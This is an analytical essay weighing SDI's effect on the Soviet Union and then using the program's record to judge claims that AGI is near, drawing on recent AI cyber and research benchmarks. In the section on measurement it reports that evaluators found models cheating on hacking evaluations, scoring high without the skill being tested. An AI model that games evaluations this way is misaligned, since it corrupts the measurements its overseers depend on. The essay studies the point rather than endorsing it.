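James Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, who had both run SDIO, made one of the boldest claims for SDI's effect on Moscow in a September 1993 paper, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). They wrote that SDI had brought the Soviet Union back to arms talks, led to the first treaties with deep nuclear cuts, and helped persuade Gorbachev to abandon the arms race. They thought this was worth many times the program's $30 billion cost, and pointed out that in January 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had cut $167 billion from five years of planned military spending. On those figures, SDI paid for itself if it caused a fifth of the saving.

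Those who argued that SDI put decisive pressure on Moscow relied mainly on statements by Soviet and Russian officials. Grigoriy Berdennikov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the Soviet Union fell because it "could not afford 'star wars' and the arms race against the West". Vladimir Lukin, the Russian ambassador in Washington, reportedly thought SDI had brought the end of the Cold War forward by five years.

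Some historians agreed more cautiously. John Lewis Gaddis, a leading Cold War historian, wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". In his book *Victory* (1994), Peter Schweizer argued that Reagan and a few advisers had planned from 1982 to attack the weak points of the Soviet economy. Schweizer interviewed Weinberger, KGB generals and Politburo members, according to Publishers Weekly. He did not deny that the Soviet Union might have collapsed anyway, according to American Heritage's *Postscript To The Cold War* (2025).

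Others gave Reagan more of the credit. Norquist wrote in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?* that the Soviet Union "didn't fall. It was pushed." *1983 Awakening from Orwell's Nightmare* (Busch and Spalding, 1993) dated the beginning of the end to the events of 1983, particularly Reagan's decisions.

Most of these writers were defending Reagan's whole campaign against the Soviet Union. American Heritage (2020) divides the campaign into seven parts, including aid to the Polish opposition and the Afghan resistance, an effort to push down the price of oil, and limits on Soviet access to Western technology. SDI belongs to one of the seven, the high-technology military buildup. Even if the campaign did serious damage, SDI's share could be large or tiny.

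The best argument for SDI in particular goes like this:

1. The Soviet economy was already in trouble, and the armed forces took a large share of it.
2. SDI threatened to move the arms race into computers, sensors and lasers, where the United States had an advantage.
3. Soviet leaders thought the United States might succeed, or at least that they would have to respond.
4. They decided that they could not afford or could not win this competition, and chose arms cuts and reform instead.

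This argument does not require SDI to have worked or to have been the only cause.

Scholars such as Raymond Garthoff, Matthew Evangelista and Celeste Wallander disagree. Podvig counts them among those who think American policy influenced events in the Soviet Union but did not cause them. According to a Carnegie Council review, Frances FitzGerald's *Way Out There in the Blue* describes SDI as technically infeasible and a threat to the basis of US-Soviet relations. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, long felt that the program had played some part in ending the Cold War, but his Potomac Institute article concludes that it was ending on its own and that SDI got in the way of an agreement.

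### Witnesses for both sides

Both sides cite some of the same witnesses. Abrahamson and Cooper cited press accounts of a February 1993 conference at Princeton where former foreign minister Alexander Bessmertnykh and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev indicated that SDI had hastened the end of the Cold War. But Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, quotes Bessmertnykh as saying that Soviet officials "very soon" realized SDI was impractical and "a fantasy", and Chernyaev as saying that American rhetoric and weapons had perhaps played no role at all.

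Bessmertnykh's two statements, which seem to come from the same conference, can both be true. SDI could have alarmed Moscow for a year or two, helped start a change in policy, and then stopped mattering. Chernyaev's statements are much harder to reconcile.

Some of the most quoted testimony is also second-hand. Marshal Akhromeyev told the American diplomat Vernon Walters that Reagan's refusal to give up SDI at Reykjavik was a "watershed event". Walters himself inferred from this that Gorbachev now believed the Soviet Union could not compete, and Akhromeyev had died by the time Abrahamson and Cooper used the story. Lukin's figure of five years, which nobody could have measured, comes from an article by Robert McFarlane, who had helped to launch SDI as a White House official.

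The denials are no more reliable. Gorbachev said in 1999, "We were not afraid of SDI," but in March 1986 he had asked his advisers whether they should stop being so afraid of it. Vitaly Shlykov, a department head in Soviet military intelligence, said nobody had considered a practical response, but the government approved D-20 and SK-1000 in 1985 and a set of countermeasures in 1987.

All of these men had reasons to remember events as they did. Abrahamson and Cooper were defending a program that the Clinton administration had just renamed and cut back. Gorbachev naturally preferred to see his reforms as a choice rather than a surrender. Oleg Baklanov, who had supervised Soviet space weapons and later joined the failed coup against Gorbachev, called SDI "a bluff and a myth" and thought Gorbachev had used it as a pretext for giving in. Documents from the 1980s are better evidence than these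 recollections, although officials were trying to persuade one another in those too.

### The cost of responding

If SDI strained the Soviet economy, the Soviet Union should have spent a lot after 1983 on things it would not otherwise have built. Its officials should also have complained about the cost before they changed policy.

Podvig found little sign of either. The most expensive projects in the Soviet response, such as the Moscow missile defense and the Energia rocket, were older than SDI, and most of the others never got beyond paper research. In the notes of the party's defense-industry department, the efficiency of military spending became a constant theme only in the second half of 1987 and a prominent one in 1988. By then the leaders had already made the main decisions about SDI. Leffler reports that Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador to Washington, wrote that the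 response to Star Wars had caused "only an acceptable small rise in defense spending".

A figure in Abrahamson and Cooper's own paper supports the same conclusion. In June 1989 the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, defended the military space budget on live television. Abrahamson and Cooper calculated from his numbers and Gorbachev's that it was a little over 5 percent of military spending. Even if military spending was a fifth of the economy, a fairly high assumption, military space programs would have cost about 1 percent of the economy. This estimate is rough, because Soviet budget figures are unreliable and it excludes ground-based defenses. But it includes all military work in space, much of which had nothing to do with SDI.

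General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy head of the General Staff, recalled that the Soviet Union had spent tens of times as much as the United States on its programs in this field. But he dated the successful Soviet test of an X-ray laser to the 1970s, so at least some of that spending came before SDI.

There is better evidence that Soviet leaders feared what a response might cost. Before leaving for Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned that the Soviet Union could be drawn into a new stage of the arms race and would lose, because the race was "already at the limit of our possibilities". This is the supporters' best document, because it dates from the time and Gorbachev was speaking to his own side. But he was also defending large concessions, which gave him a reason to make the alternative sound terrible. Two days after the summit, he told the Politburo that the Americans were wrong to think they could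 exhaust the Soviet Union.

Gorbachev probably wanted to avoid that expense, and SDI was one of the reasons he expected it. That is a much weaker claim than Berdennikov's, because the Soviet government could not have gone bankrupt from an arms race it decided not to join.

### Leverage that Reagan would not use

SDI could also have given American negotiators something to trade. If it did, Soviet leaders should have offered more after SDI began than before, and done so in exchange for limits on the program.

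Podvig argues that Moscow never considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI, because it wanted to cut missiles anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to remove first. He is probably right about the motive but goes too far in denying that there was a trade. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons on condition that SDI stay in the laboratory, which was an exchange even if he wanted both parts of it.

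Some Americans hoped to make this kind of exchange. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, called SDI "the quintessential bargaining chip". Before Reykjavik, Secretary of State George Shultz advised Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had won a major concession. He meant limits that would not hold back the United States, since the technology was not ready to test. Yonas thinks this would have worked, but Reagan refused because he wanted the shield itself.

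SDI could be useful as a bargaining chip only if Reagan was willing to give it up. Gorbachev eventually agreed to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles without getting any new limits on SDI, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the program. Abrahamson and Cooper could reply that Gorbachev gave in because Reagan had stood firm. But the argument in the memorandum closest to the decision was based on Reagan's political weakness at home, not on the strength of his missile-defense program.

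SDI's opponents made a bad prediction here too. In the winter of 1984–85, four former senior officials, including Robert McNamara, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could have good arms agreements or Star Wars as it stood, but that it was "wholly impossible to do both". The United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile treaty in 1987 and the START treaty in July 1991, while SDI was still running. The critics had overestimated how long Moscow would let SDI block an agreement.

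### More work on missiles

Many American planners hoped that even a partial defense would make ballistic missiles a poor investment, as the Fletcher team had argued in 1984. If that argument was right, Soviet planners should have canceled missiles, delayed new ones or moved money into weapons that SDI could not stop, such as bombers and cruise missiles.

The Soviets planned more work on ballistic missiles. The SP-2000 program set out to improve four types of intercontinental missile, partly by helping them get through a space-based defense. It also included research, begun before 1985, on two new submarine missiles, and in 1987 the government added the Albatros gliding warhead. The program also covered cruise missiles, including a strange proposal to carry long-range ones on heavy transport helicopters, but these were meant to supplement ballistic missiles, not replace them.

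Wood and Canavan had a serious argument that protecting missiles from lasers would leave the Soviet Union with fewer warheads. But according to Podvig, Soviet engineers expected such small losses in performance that these had almost no effect on the plans. The engineers never had to prove their estimate by deploying the changes.

SDI therefore failed to discourage Soviet missile work. Podvig goes further and says it had exactly the opposite effect. SDI did encourage missile research, but his claim is too strong for the forces themselves, because the Soviet Union never put the planned countermeasures into service. In the same years, it agreed to destroy more than 1,800 missiles under the 1987 treaty, though not because of SDI.

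### Fear of falling behind

The remaining possibility is that SDI convinced Soviet leaders their system could not keep up with the West. If so, we would expect them to have cited SDI when they argued for reform, and to have made their boldest reforms when they were most worried about it.

Soviet officials did worry about the program. Evgeny Velikhov, who led the 1983 review of beam weapons, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts had been convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990. Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had believed the United States already had a successful technology. Gorbachev had been told in briefings before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind. Because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, hearing that it was behind could have been more damaging than a cost estimate.

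But Soviet leaders had plenty of evidence besides SDI that they were falling behind. Leffler points out that Gorbachev's colleagues knew the system needed a radical overhaul before he took office. Dobrynin blamed economic isolation, low investment and a lack of innovation. The historian Chris Miller, whom Leffler cites, found that Gorbachev and his advisers paid far more attention to the Japanese and Chinese economies than to the American one.

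Retired general Wesley Clark takes a position between the two camps, according to The Nation's *Cold War to Star Wars*. He thinks Soviet military backwardness was perhaps the most painful part of the gap with the West and that Reagan's buildup made it worse, but that decades of containment and the loss of faith in communism mattered far more. On this account, SDI would be one especially visible reminder of a weakness the Soviets already had.

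The timing does not fit a large effect. Soviet fear of SDI was strongest in 1985 and 1986 and had faded a good deal by early 1987. The free elections in Poland and Hungary, the opening of the Berlin Wall and the unification of Germany all came after Reagan left office in January 1989. SDI could still have contributed by pushing Gorbachev into early reforms that later got out of his control. This is the most plausible version of the claim and also the hardest to test. Historians would need records of Soviet leaders choosing a reform because of SDI, but supporters rely mostly on officials who said so afterward.

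### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In August 1993 the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* summarized a New York Times story based on four unnamed former Reagan administration officials. They said the Pentagon had rigged a crucial interceptor test in 1984 and faked other data to feed the Soviet Union "half-truths and lies". The deception had supposedly misled Congress and helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars.

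The test was the last of four in the Homing Overlay Experiment, which the Army had begun planning in 1976. Each time, the Army launched a target from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein in the Pacific. The interceptor was supposed to find the target with an infrared sensor and collide with it. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), a history by the Army's SMDC/ARSTRAT Historical Office, reports that the first three attempts failed and the fourth hit. The Independent reported that one of the anonymous officials said, "We rigged the test." The officials claimed that radio beacons had guaranteed the hit.

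The Independent reported that Weinberger denied the allegation and that Les Aspin, the new defense secretary, ordered an inquiry. Eugene Fox, a retired general who had commanded the Army's missile-defense organization, said the experiment had "complete scientific integrity", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* (1993).

In July 1994 GAO found that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits, to influence Soviet views of American missile defense, but that the hit in the fourth test was real. The deception plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and officials dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target but did not interfere with the interceptor. In the fourth test, the interceptor steered by its own sensor rather than a beacon, and the collision, not an explosive charge,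 destroyed the target.

GAO did find that the Pentagon had kept from Congress both the deception plan and the fact that engineers had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO considered the change to the target a reasonable precaution, because nobody was sure how well the sensor would work. But anyone in Washington or Moscow who did not know about it could have overestimated what the interceptor could do against a real warhead.

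No public evidence shows that Moscow was misled. The GAO investigated what happened in the tests and what officials told Congress, not what Soviet analysts believed. The plan never produced a fake success for them to see, because the first three tests failed. The fourth test was a hit, and it could have influenced the Soviet Union's approval of its big package of projects 13 months later, but Podvig does not connect any Soviet program to the experiment.

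The figure of tens of billions is also doubtful because, although Moscow spent heavily on space and missile defense, much of that money went to projects that began before the alleged deception. The anonymous officials seem to have credited their own scheme with this spending. McFarlane has called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". Yonas answered that "there was no sting, there was no plan".

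### What Moscow had to believe

None of the four kinds of pressure required a working shield. According to Yonas, SDI had few if any technical accomplishments in 1986, the year Gorbachev tried hardest to limit it. Soviet leaders only had to believe that SDI might work or might produce something else dangerous, such as a weapon that could strike the ground from orbit.

By Podvig's account, Soviet military planners did not specifically consider SDI until about 1985. By then the United States had set up an office for the program, given it a large budget and begun to award contracts. Soviet officials seem to have reacted more to these signs of commitment than to Reagan's speech.

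Abrahamson and Cooper's paper gives some support to this idea, though they may not have intended it to. They argued that the Pentagon would have spent about $30 billion on the same technologies even without SDI. Before the program existed, the government had planned to spend about $15 billion on them in fiscal years 1984 to 1988. If that is true, SDI added little money in those years. It did add a single organization, the president's personal backing and enormous publicity. Any special effect on Moscow must have come mostly from those, because Soviet analysts would have faced much the same American research either way.

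SDI's political effect weakened as Soviet leaders became less worried. By 1987 they had detailed plans for cheap countermeasures, and Gorbachev trusted Reagan more, so they could accept some uncertainty about whether the technology would work. Scientists' doubts alone don't explain the change, because Velikhov's group had been skeptical from the start and the government approved the 1985 package anyway.

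The effect on the defense industry lasted longer. In 1989 and 1990, Soviet weapons builders were still citing SDI to justify an anti-satellite weapon that the Foreign Ministry wanted to cancel. They could make this argument without believing in the shield, because no one in the government could rule it out.

### Effects that nobody wanted

SDI clearly affected the Soviet Union. In an early version of his study, Podvig (2013) wrote that it "undeniably played a significant role" in how the nuclear confrontation ended. In the later version, he concludes that SDI affected Soviet policy but did not bring the end of the Cold War closer. The two statements are compatible, because SDI could have played a significant role by making the confrontation harder to end.

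It is unclear whether Washington intended SDI to break the Soviet Union. Weinberger spoke of "economic warfare" and of using American technology to strain the Soviet economy. But according to Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, nobody argued for trying to bring the country down when a group of senior officials that included Weinberger met in November 1983 to settle policy toward Moscow. Shultz later said that Reagan had no strategy to spend the Soviets into the ground. Leffler, who reports both accounts, thinks Reagan did more to end the Cold War by winning Gorbachev's trust than by building weapons.

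Reagan wanted both a missile shield and fewer nuclear weapons, but SDI hindered the reductions. The dispute over SDI at Reykjavik delayed an agreement on intermediate-range missiles for about four and a half months, until Gorbachev separated the two issues. Soviet negotiators kept SDI tied to the START talks on long-range weapons until 1989. Other disagreements also slowed those talks, so nobody can say how much SDI delayed START.

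Some critics blame SDI for a much greater loss. *The Nation* argued that it prevented the abolition of nuclear weapons. Yet SDI had also helped to make Reagan an abolitionist, because he thought a shield would protect countries that disarmed from those that cheated. And Reagan and Gorbachev were a long way from a treaty that their governments would accept. Senator Sam Nunn said that such a deal would have been the most painfully embarrassing example of American ineptitude of the century. SDI deprived the two countries of a chance to try for abolition, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than losing abolition itself.

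SDI also strengthened the Soviet officials who least wanted an agreement. Podvig concludes that it mostly emboldened people who saw security as confrontation and benefited from the arms race. Soviet leaders then had to restrain their own weapons builders while negotiating with Reagan. Podvig argues that failed talks would have led to a new arms race even if SDI's technology fell short of expectations, because the Soviet Union could still have deployed anti-satellite weapons and improved missiles.

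The belief that SDI won the Cold War may have had consequences. Podvig's *Shooting down the Star Wars myth* argues that it encourages people to think missile defense will make the world safer. Clark blamed a broader version of the belief for the Iraq war. In his view, officials who thought American military pressure had brought down the Soviet Union expected military force to bring democracy to the Middle East. The war had many other causes, and Clark was a political opponent of the officials he criticized.

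## 2020 to 2026: the record of missile defense as a reason to doubt AGI claims

Writers who doubt that AGI is near seldom cite SDI. When they want a warning from past defense programs, they usually choose Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's AI program of the same years. Hardly anyone has argued in detail that SDI's failure is a reason to doubt claims about AGI, so anyone who wants to test that argument has to construct it first.

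### Which precedents the skeptics use

Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, took Strategic Computing as a warning. Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) did the same in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the program "failed hard in the eyes of the Pentagon" and that funders then avoided AI for years and abandoned promising research. But these three supported military AI, and feared that officials would again expect too much, lose patience after the first setbacks and stop funding a technology that deserved the money.

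The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cited the same program more skeptically in 2025. It called the program a universally acknowledged failure and said that progress in the 1980s, as now, depended on more computing power and data rather than revolutionary science. The program did advance parallel computing and speech recognition, so "universally" is too strong. The point about scale also supports the optimists' case, because more computing power and data are a large part of why computers can now transcribe speech and write programs.

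Horowitz and Kahn returned to the subject in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, this time using electricity and the combustion engine as precedents. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not get power outlets until many years later. A German engineer invented the modern engine in 1876, but the American company Ford was the first to dominate the car market, thanks to better production. They concluded that Washington should worry less about reaching AGI first and more about putting existing AI to use, though they said officials should keep thinking about AGI. In June of that year, they had argued in AI Frontiers that comparing AI with nuclear weapons inflates expectations.

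Other skeptics use different historical comparisons, or none. An article in Lawfare compares the fear of losing an AI race to the red scares and the domino theory. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) argues instead that the term has no clear definition. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, compares talk of AGI with talk of cyberwar, which exaggerated the danger of catastrophic attacks and neglected everyday espionage.

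Two authors name Reagan's program, but neither uses it to argue that AGI is far away. Lin treats SDI as an example of military optimism and discusses AI separately. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon mentions the Star Wars shield as something people imagine AGI might finally deliver. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical American device that could shoot down every Soviet missile. It uses the device to warn that superintelligence would be dangerously powerful, rather than to cast doubt on it.

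### Why planners expect too much

Lin gives psychological, cultural and organizational reasons why American planners overrate new weapons. One psychological reason is the planning fallacy, the habit of estimating from the best case and ignoring how similar projects turned out. His example is a $175 billion defense of the whole continental United States within three years, which describes Golden Dome without naming it. People also tend to settle on their first impression of a program, which is usually favorable because nobody starts a program without some good news. And they accept a welcome claim if they can believe it, but an unwelcome one only if they must.

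The cultural reasons include the memory of radar and the atomic bomb in the Second World War, and the military's "can-do" ethos. SDI is one of Lin's two examples of that ethos. He quotes Abrahamson's belief that the country could do "just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it". Weinberger thought the goal was so desirable that engineers would surely solve any problem that came up.

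For organizational reasons, a manager whose program might lose its funding or be canceled has little incentive to be frank about its problems. Some managers exaggerate on purpose and others convince themselves, and Lin notes that outsiders can't tell the difference. The difference may not matter much to listeners. The officials who investigated the X-ray laser dispute accepted that Teller's optimism was his own opinion, but that did not make his letters more accurate.

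Lin also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage because the enemy won't respond. In the early 1970s, the United States began to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, expecting to stay ahead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with bigger missiles that could carry more warheads.

Lin leaves AI off his list of overrated weapons because he considers it a different kind of technology. He calls lasers, rail guns and interceptors artifactual technologies. They supply physical power, and physics and manufacturing limit how fast they improve. An architectural technology organizes things that already exist, as the assembly line and the shipping container did. Defense start-ups present AI as the best example, because a company can revise software quickly without building a new factory.

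Lin accepts only part of this. Most military systems combine both kinds of technology, he writes, and institutions slow down even software. He also cites an Air Force test of a program that looked for missiles in images. Its developers trained it on one missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, while reporting 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. He therefore wants officials to judge military AI case by case. The test dates from 2021, so it is weak evidence about current models. Lin is also writing about military AI rather than AGI.

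The distinction helps AI less than the start-ups suggest, because SDI's battle-management software was architectural by Lin's definition and was among the most doubtful parts of the program.

### The argument from SDI, premise by premise

With Lin's explanation added, the argument for doubting AGI claims looks like this:

1. SDI's supporters promised more than their evidence justified, and the shield never came.
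2. They did so largely because their budgets, careers and hopes depended on a favorable answer.
3. People who say that AGI is near are in a similar position.
4. Forecasts by people in that position usually turn out to be too optimistic.
5. Officials should therefore discount claims that AGI is near.

The third premise has plenty of support. The AI Now Institute says the promise of AGI is central to the companies' pitch to investors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, marked President Trump's second inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Lindsay adds that big AI companies can gain from safety rules that burden smaller rivals, and that defense contractors can gain from the fear of a Chinese victory.

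The goal of AGI also shifts, as SDI's did. According to Horowitz and Kahn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Trump shortly before the inauguration that AGI would arrive during his term. By that August, Altman was calling AGI "not a useful concept". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with matching human thought.

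The similarity is weaker in who controls the evidence. The data on the X-ray laser were secret. AI companies also choose which results to publish, but outsiders can test many of their models. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests and reached a compatible result.

The fourth premise depends on which technologies AGI is compared with. Nationwide missile defenses have a terrible record, because nobody has built one that can stop a large attack. DARPA's goals of 1983 were met, but decades late. Electricity and engines took a long time to deliver the benefits expected of them, while the atomic bomb arrived within a few years.

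Whether missile defense is a good reference class for AI claims depends on why the Strategic Defense Initiative failed. Reagan's shield had to work the first time, against an enemy who would study it and redesign his missiles, and nobody could test it realistically. A laboratory trying to build a more capable AI model can test it realistically, fail repeatedly and try again, and no enemy makes the next mathematics problem harder in response. Missile defense is therefore a poor reference class for whether AI can reach some level of ability, but a much better one for claims about what AI could do to an enemy.

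Lin's selection of cases can also mislead. He looks at missile defense, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, and supporters made extravagant claims for all four. The Navy, for example, spent about $500 million on its rail gun over 15 years and canceled it in 2021. These cases can show that experts and officials sometimes promise too much, and Lin claims little more than that. To estimate how often they do, he would also need to count the equally confident claims that came true.

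Lin also gives one important counterexample. In 1977 government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system that became GPS, because the armed forces had not formally established that they needed it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Now almost every American military vehicle and missile uses GPS, and the Pentagon worries about depending on it too much. He explains such cases with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

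The assessment of what SDI produced also depends on when it is made. Lin writes that SDI produced no deployed defensive weapon, but the interceptors in Alaska derive partly from its experiments.

Even if all four premises are true, "discount" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean giving the leaders' claims less weight or judging AGI less likely. Take an official who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within some period. To use made-up figures, company leaders might have a 90 percent chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise the official's estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 percent. The leaders' incentives make their announcement almost worthless as evidence, so the official has to look for other evidence. But those incentives don't make AGI less likely, so they are no reason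 to go below 20 percent.

### Measurement and money

AI has far more of that other evidence than SDI did. SDIO could measure the power of a laser or the accuracy of one interceptor, but never how well the whole defense would work. A tester can give an AI model a complete task, such as breaking into a network, repeat it many times, and give it to the next model a few months later. But in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats can get a high score without having the skill the test is supposed to measure, much as the glowing reflectors made the X-ray laser look brighter than it was.

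Private companies and investors pay for most advanced AI, whereas Congress paid for SDI. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in American data centers will total $3 trillion by 2029, about a hundred times what the government spent on SDI in nine years, before adjusting for inflation. People risking their own money have a strong reason to check what they are buying, but they can all be wrong at once, and Lindsay suspects a bubble. They also don't need AGI to make a profit, so their spending is better evidence that AI is useful than that AGI is close. Lin's remedies for excessive optimism include independent reviews and funding a program in stages. A government can impose these on a weapon it is buying, but it has much less control over an industry that can continue without its money.

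### The physicists' method applied to AI

The American Physical Society's study group compared the laser power that laboratories had reached in 1987 with the power a weapon needed. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for AGI as a whole, because people haven't agreed on the performance it requires, but they can make one for narrower abilities that AGI would need or that people expect it to have.

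AISI measures hacking with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and, unlike earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on December 1. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different test, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

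In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can plan research, using eight open-ended problems typical of work at leading AI laboratories. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every case, wrote the code. They recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. A model that reached the same score with half the computing power counted as twice as good.

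*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark with a similar name, tests whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, which is harder to check. It compares their answers with the judgments of experienced researchers on 92 pairs.

| Required performance | Result in 2026 | Remaining gap | Rate of closure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a hardened simulated network without help | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | None under the test conditions | In April the best model finished a much easier network in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
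| Find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems | GPT-6 Astra had 39 percent success on Hard challenges and none on Elite ones | Most Hard challenges and all Elite ones | GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had 17 percent on Hard and none on Elite | Irregular |
| Use experiments as efficiently as the best recruited expert | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient | None | Efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 | Jaffe and Sherburn |
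| Judge research proposals as experienced researchers do | Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time; other researchers agreed about 77 percent | 17 percentage points | Unknown | Baig and colleagues |

The most impressive result is on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

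Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the attacker: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Human defenders might have noticed the attack and shut it down. The test therefore shows what the model can do to a well-built network that no one is actively defending. In missile-defense terms, it goes well beyond measuring a laser in a laboratory but falls short of a trial against an opponent who adapts.

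AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing. It measures the longest tasks that models can complete on their own with 80 percent reliability, judging length by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. SDIO's Louis Marquet had claimed a tenfold increase in the brightness of beam weapons every two to three years. A tenfold increase in task length takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 27 months at AISI's earlier estimate and 16 at the later one.

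These rates are less reliable than they look. AISI found that giving models more computing power during a test changes both their scores and the apparent pace of progress at the frontier. The 4.7-month estimate applies to one particular limit on that computing power.

TasteVal shows even more clearly how much the choice of measure matters. At a doubling every 3 months, efficiency would rise eightfold in nine months. But Jaffe and Sherburn also found that final scores have been doubling only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. Three doublings at that rate would take more than three and a half years. Models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, but their final results have improved much more slowly. The comparison with humans is also rough. There were only about three experts per problem, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.3-fold advantage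 runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

Models are still clearly worse than people at judging proposals. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement, so Claude Fable 5 covered only about a third of the distance from guessing to the level of another researcher. A model could disagree with the researchers and be right, but with open-ended work there is usually no quick way to find out. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that is right, the abilities that are easiest to measure are also improving fastest, and an average of published benchmarks will make AGI look closer than it is.

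One reason for the physicists' pessimism applies less to AI. In a laser weapon, progress on one part could make another part harder to build, since a more powerful beam put more heat into the mirrors. AI models usually improve at many things at once. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three sets of tests from Irregular, though all three were about hacking.

### Can AGI be built?

SDI's failure provides almost no evidence that AGI is impossible. Even the physicists who doubted beam weapons found no law of nature that ruled out such weapons, and human brains show that matter can be arranged to think.

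Lindsay doubts AGI claims for a philosophical reason. He argues that machines can't make real commitments to anything, quoting the philosopher John Haugeland's line that "computers don't give a damn". He thinks that in war, AI can predict and automated weapons can act, but people still have to supply the goals and values that guide a decision. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero".

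Lindsay has a good point about who should decide what a war is for, but it does not follow that AI can't do most cognitive work. Lawyers and engineers also take goals from clients, and most of their work comes after the goals are set. Lindsay's conclusion is easier to reach because he defines AGI as a single system that surpasses people in every area, a much higher standard than matching them across most cognitive work.

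Many AI researchers have had a narrower doubt. In a survey of nearly 500 of them, published in March 2025 and cited by the AI Now Institute, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers concerned only that approach and predate the models of 2026. The institute also cites scholars who argue that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already created. That is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy, where the models found ways in that nobody had planted.

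### Will it come by a given date?

SDI gives officials better grounds for doubting dates, because its managers missed even their deadlines for deciding whether to build something. AGI's supporters have named dates too. Altman's forecast to Trump runs until January 2029, when Trump also wanted Golden Dome to be fully operational. In September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that the latest predictions were one to three years, which would mean September 2027 at the latest. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer.

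Forecasters with less at stake expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

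These answers do not directly contradict Brundage, because the milestones are so different. AI could do most valuable computer work and still do worse than the best tenth of judges or novelists. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Zero Energy result. Still, a difference as large as twenty years is a reason for officials not to plan on the companies' dates alone.

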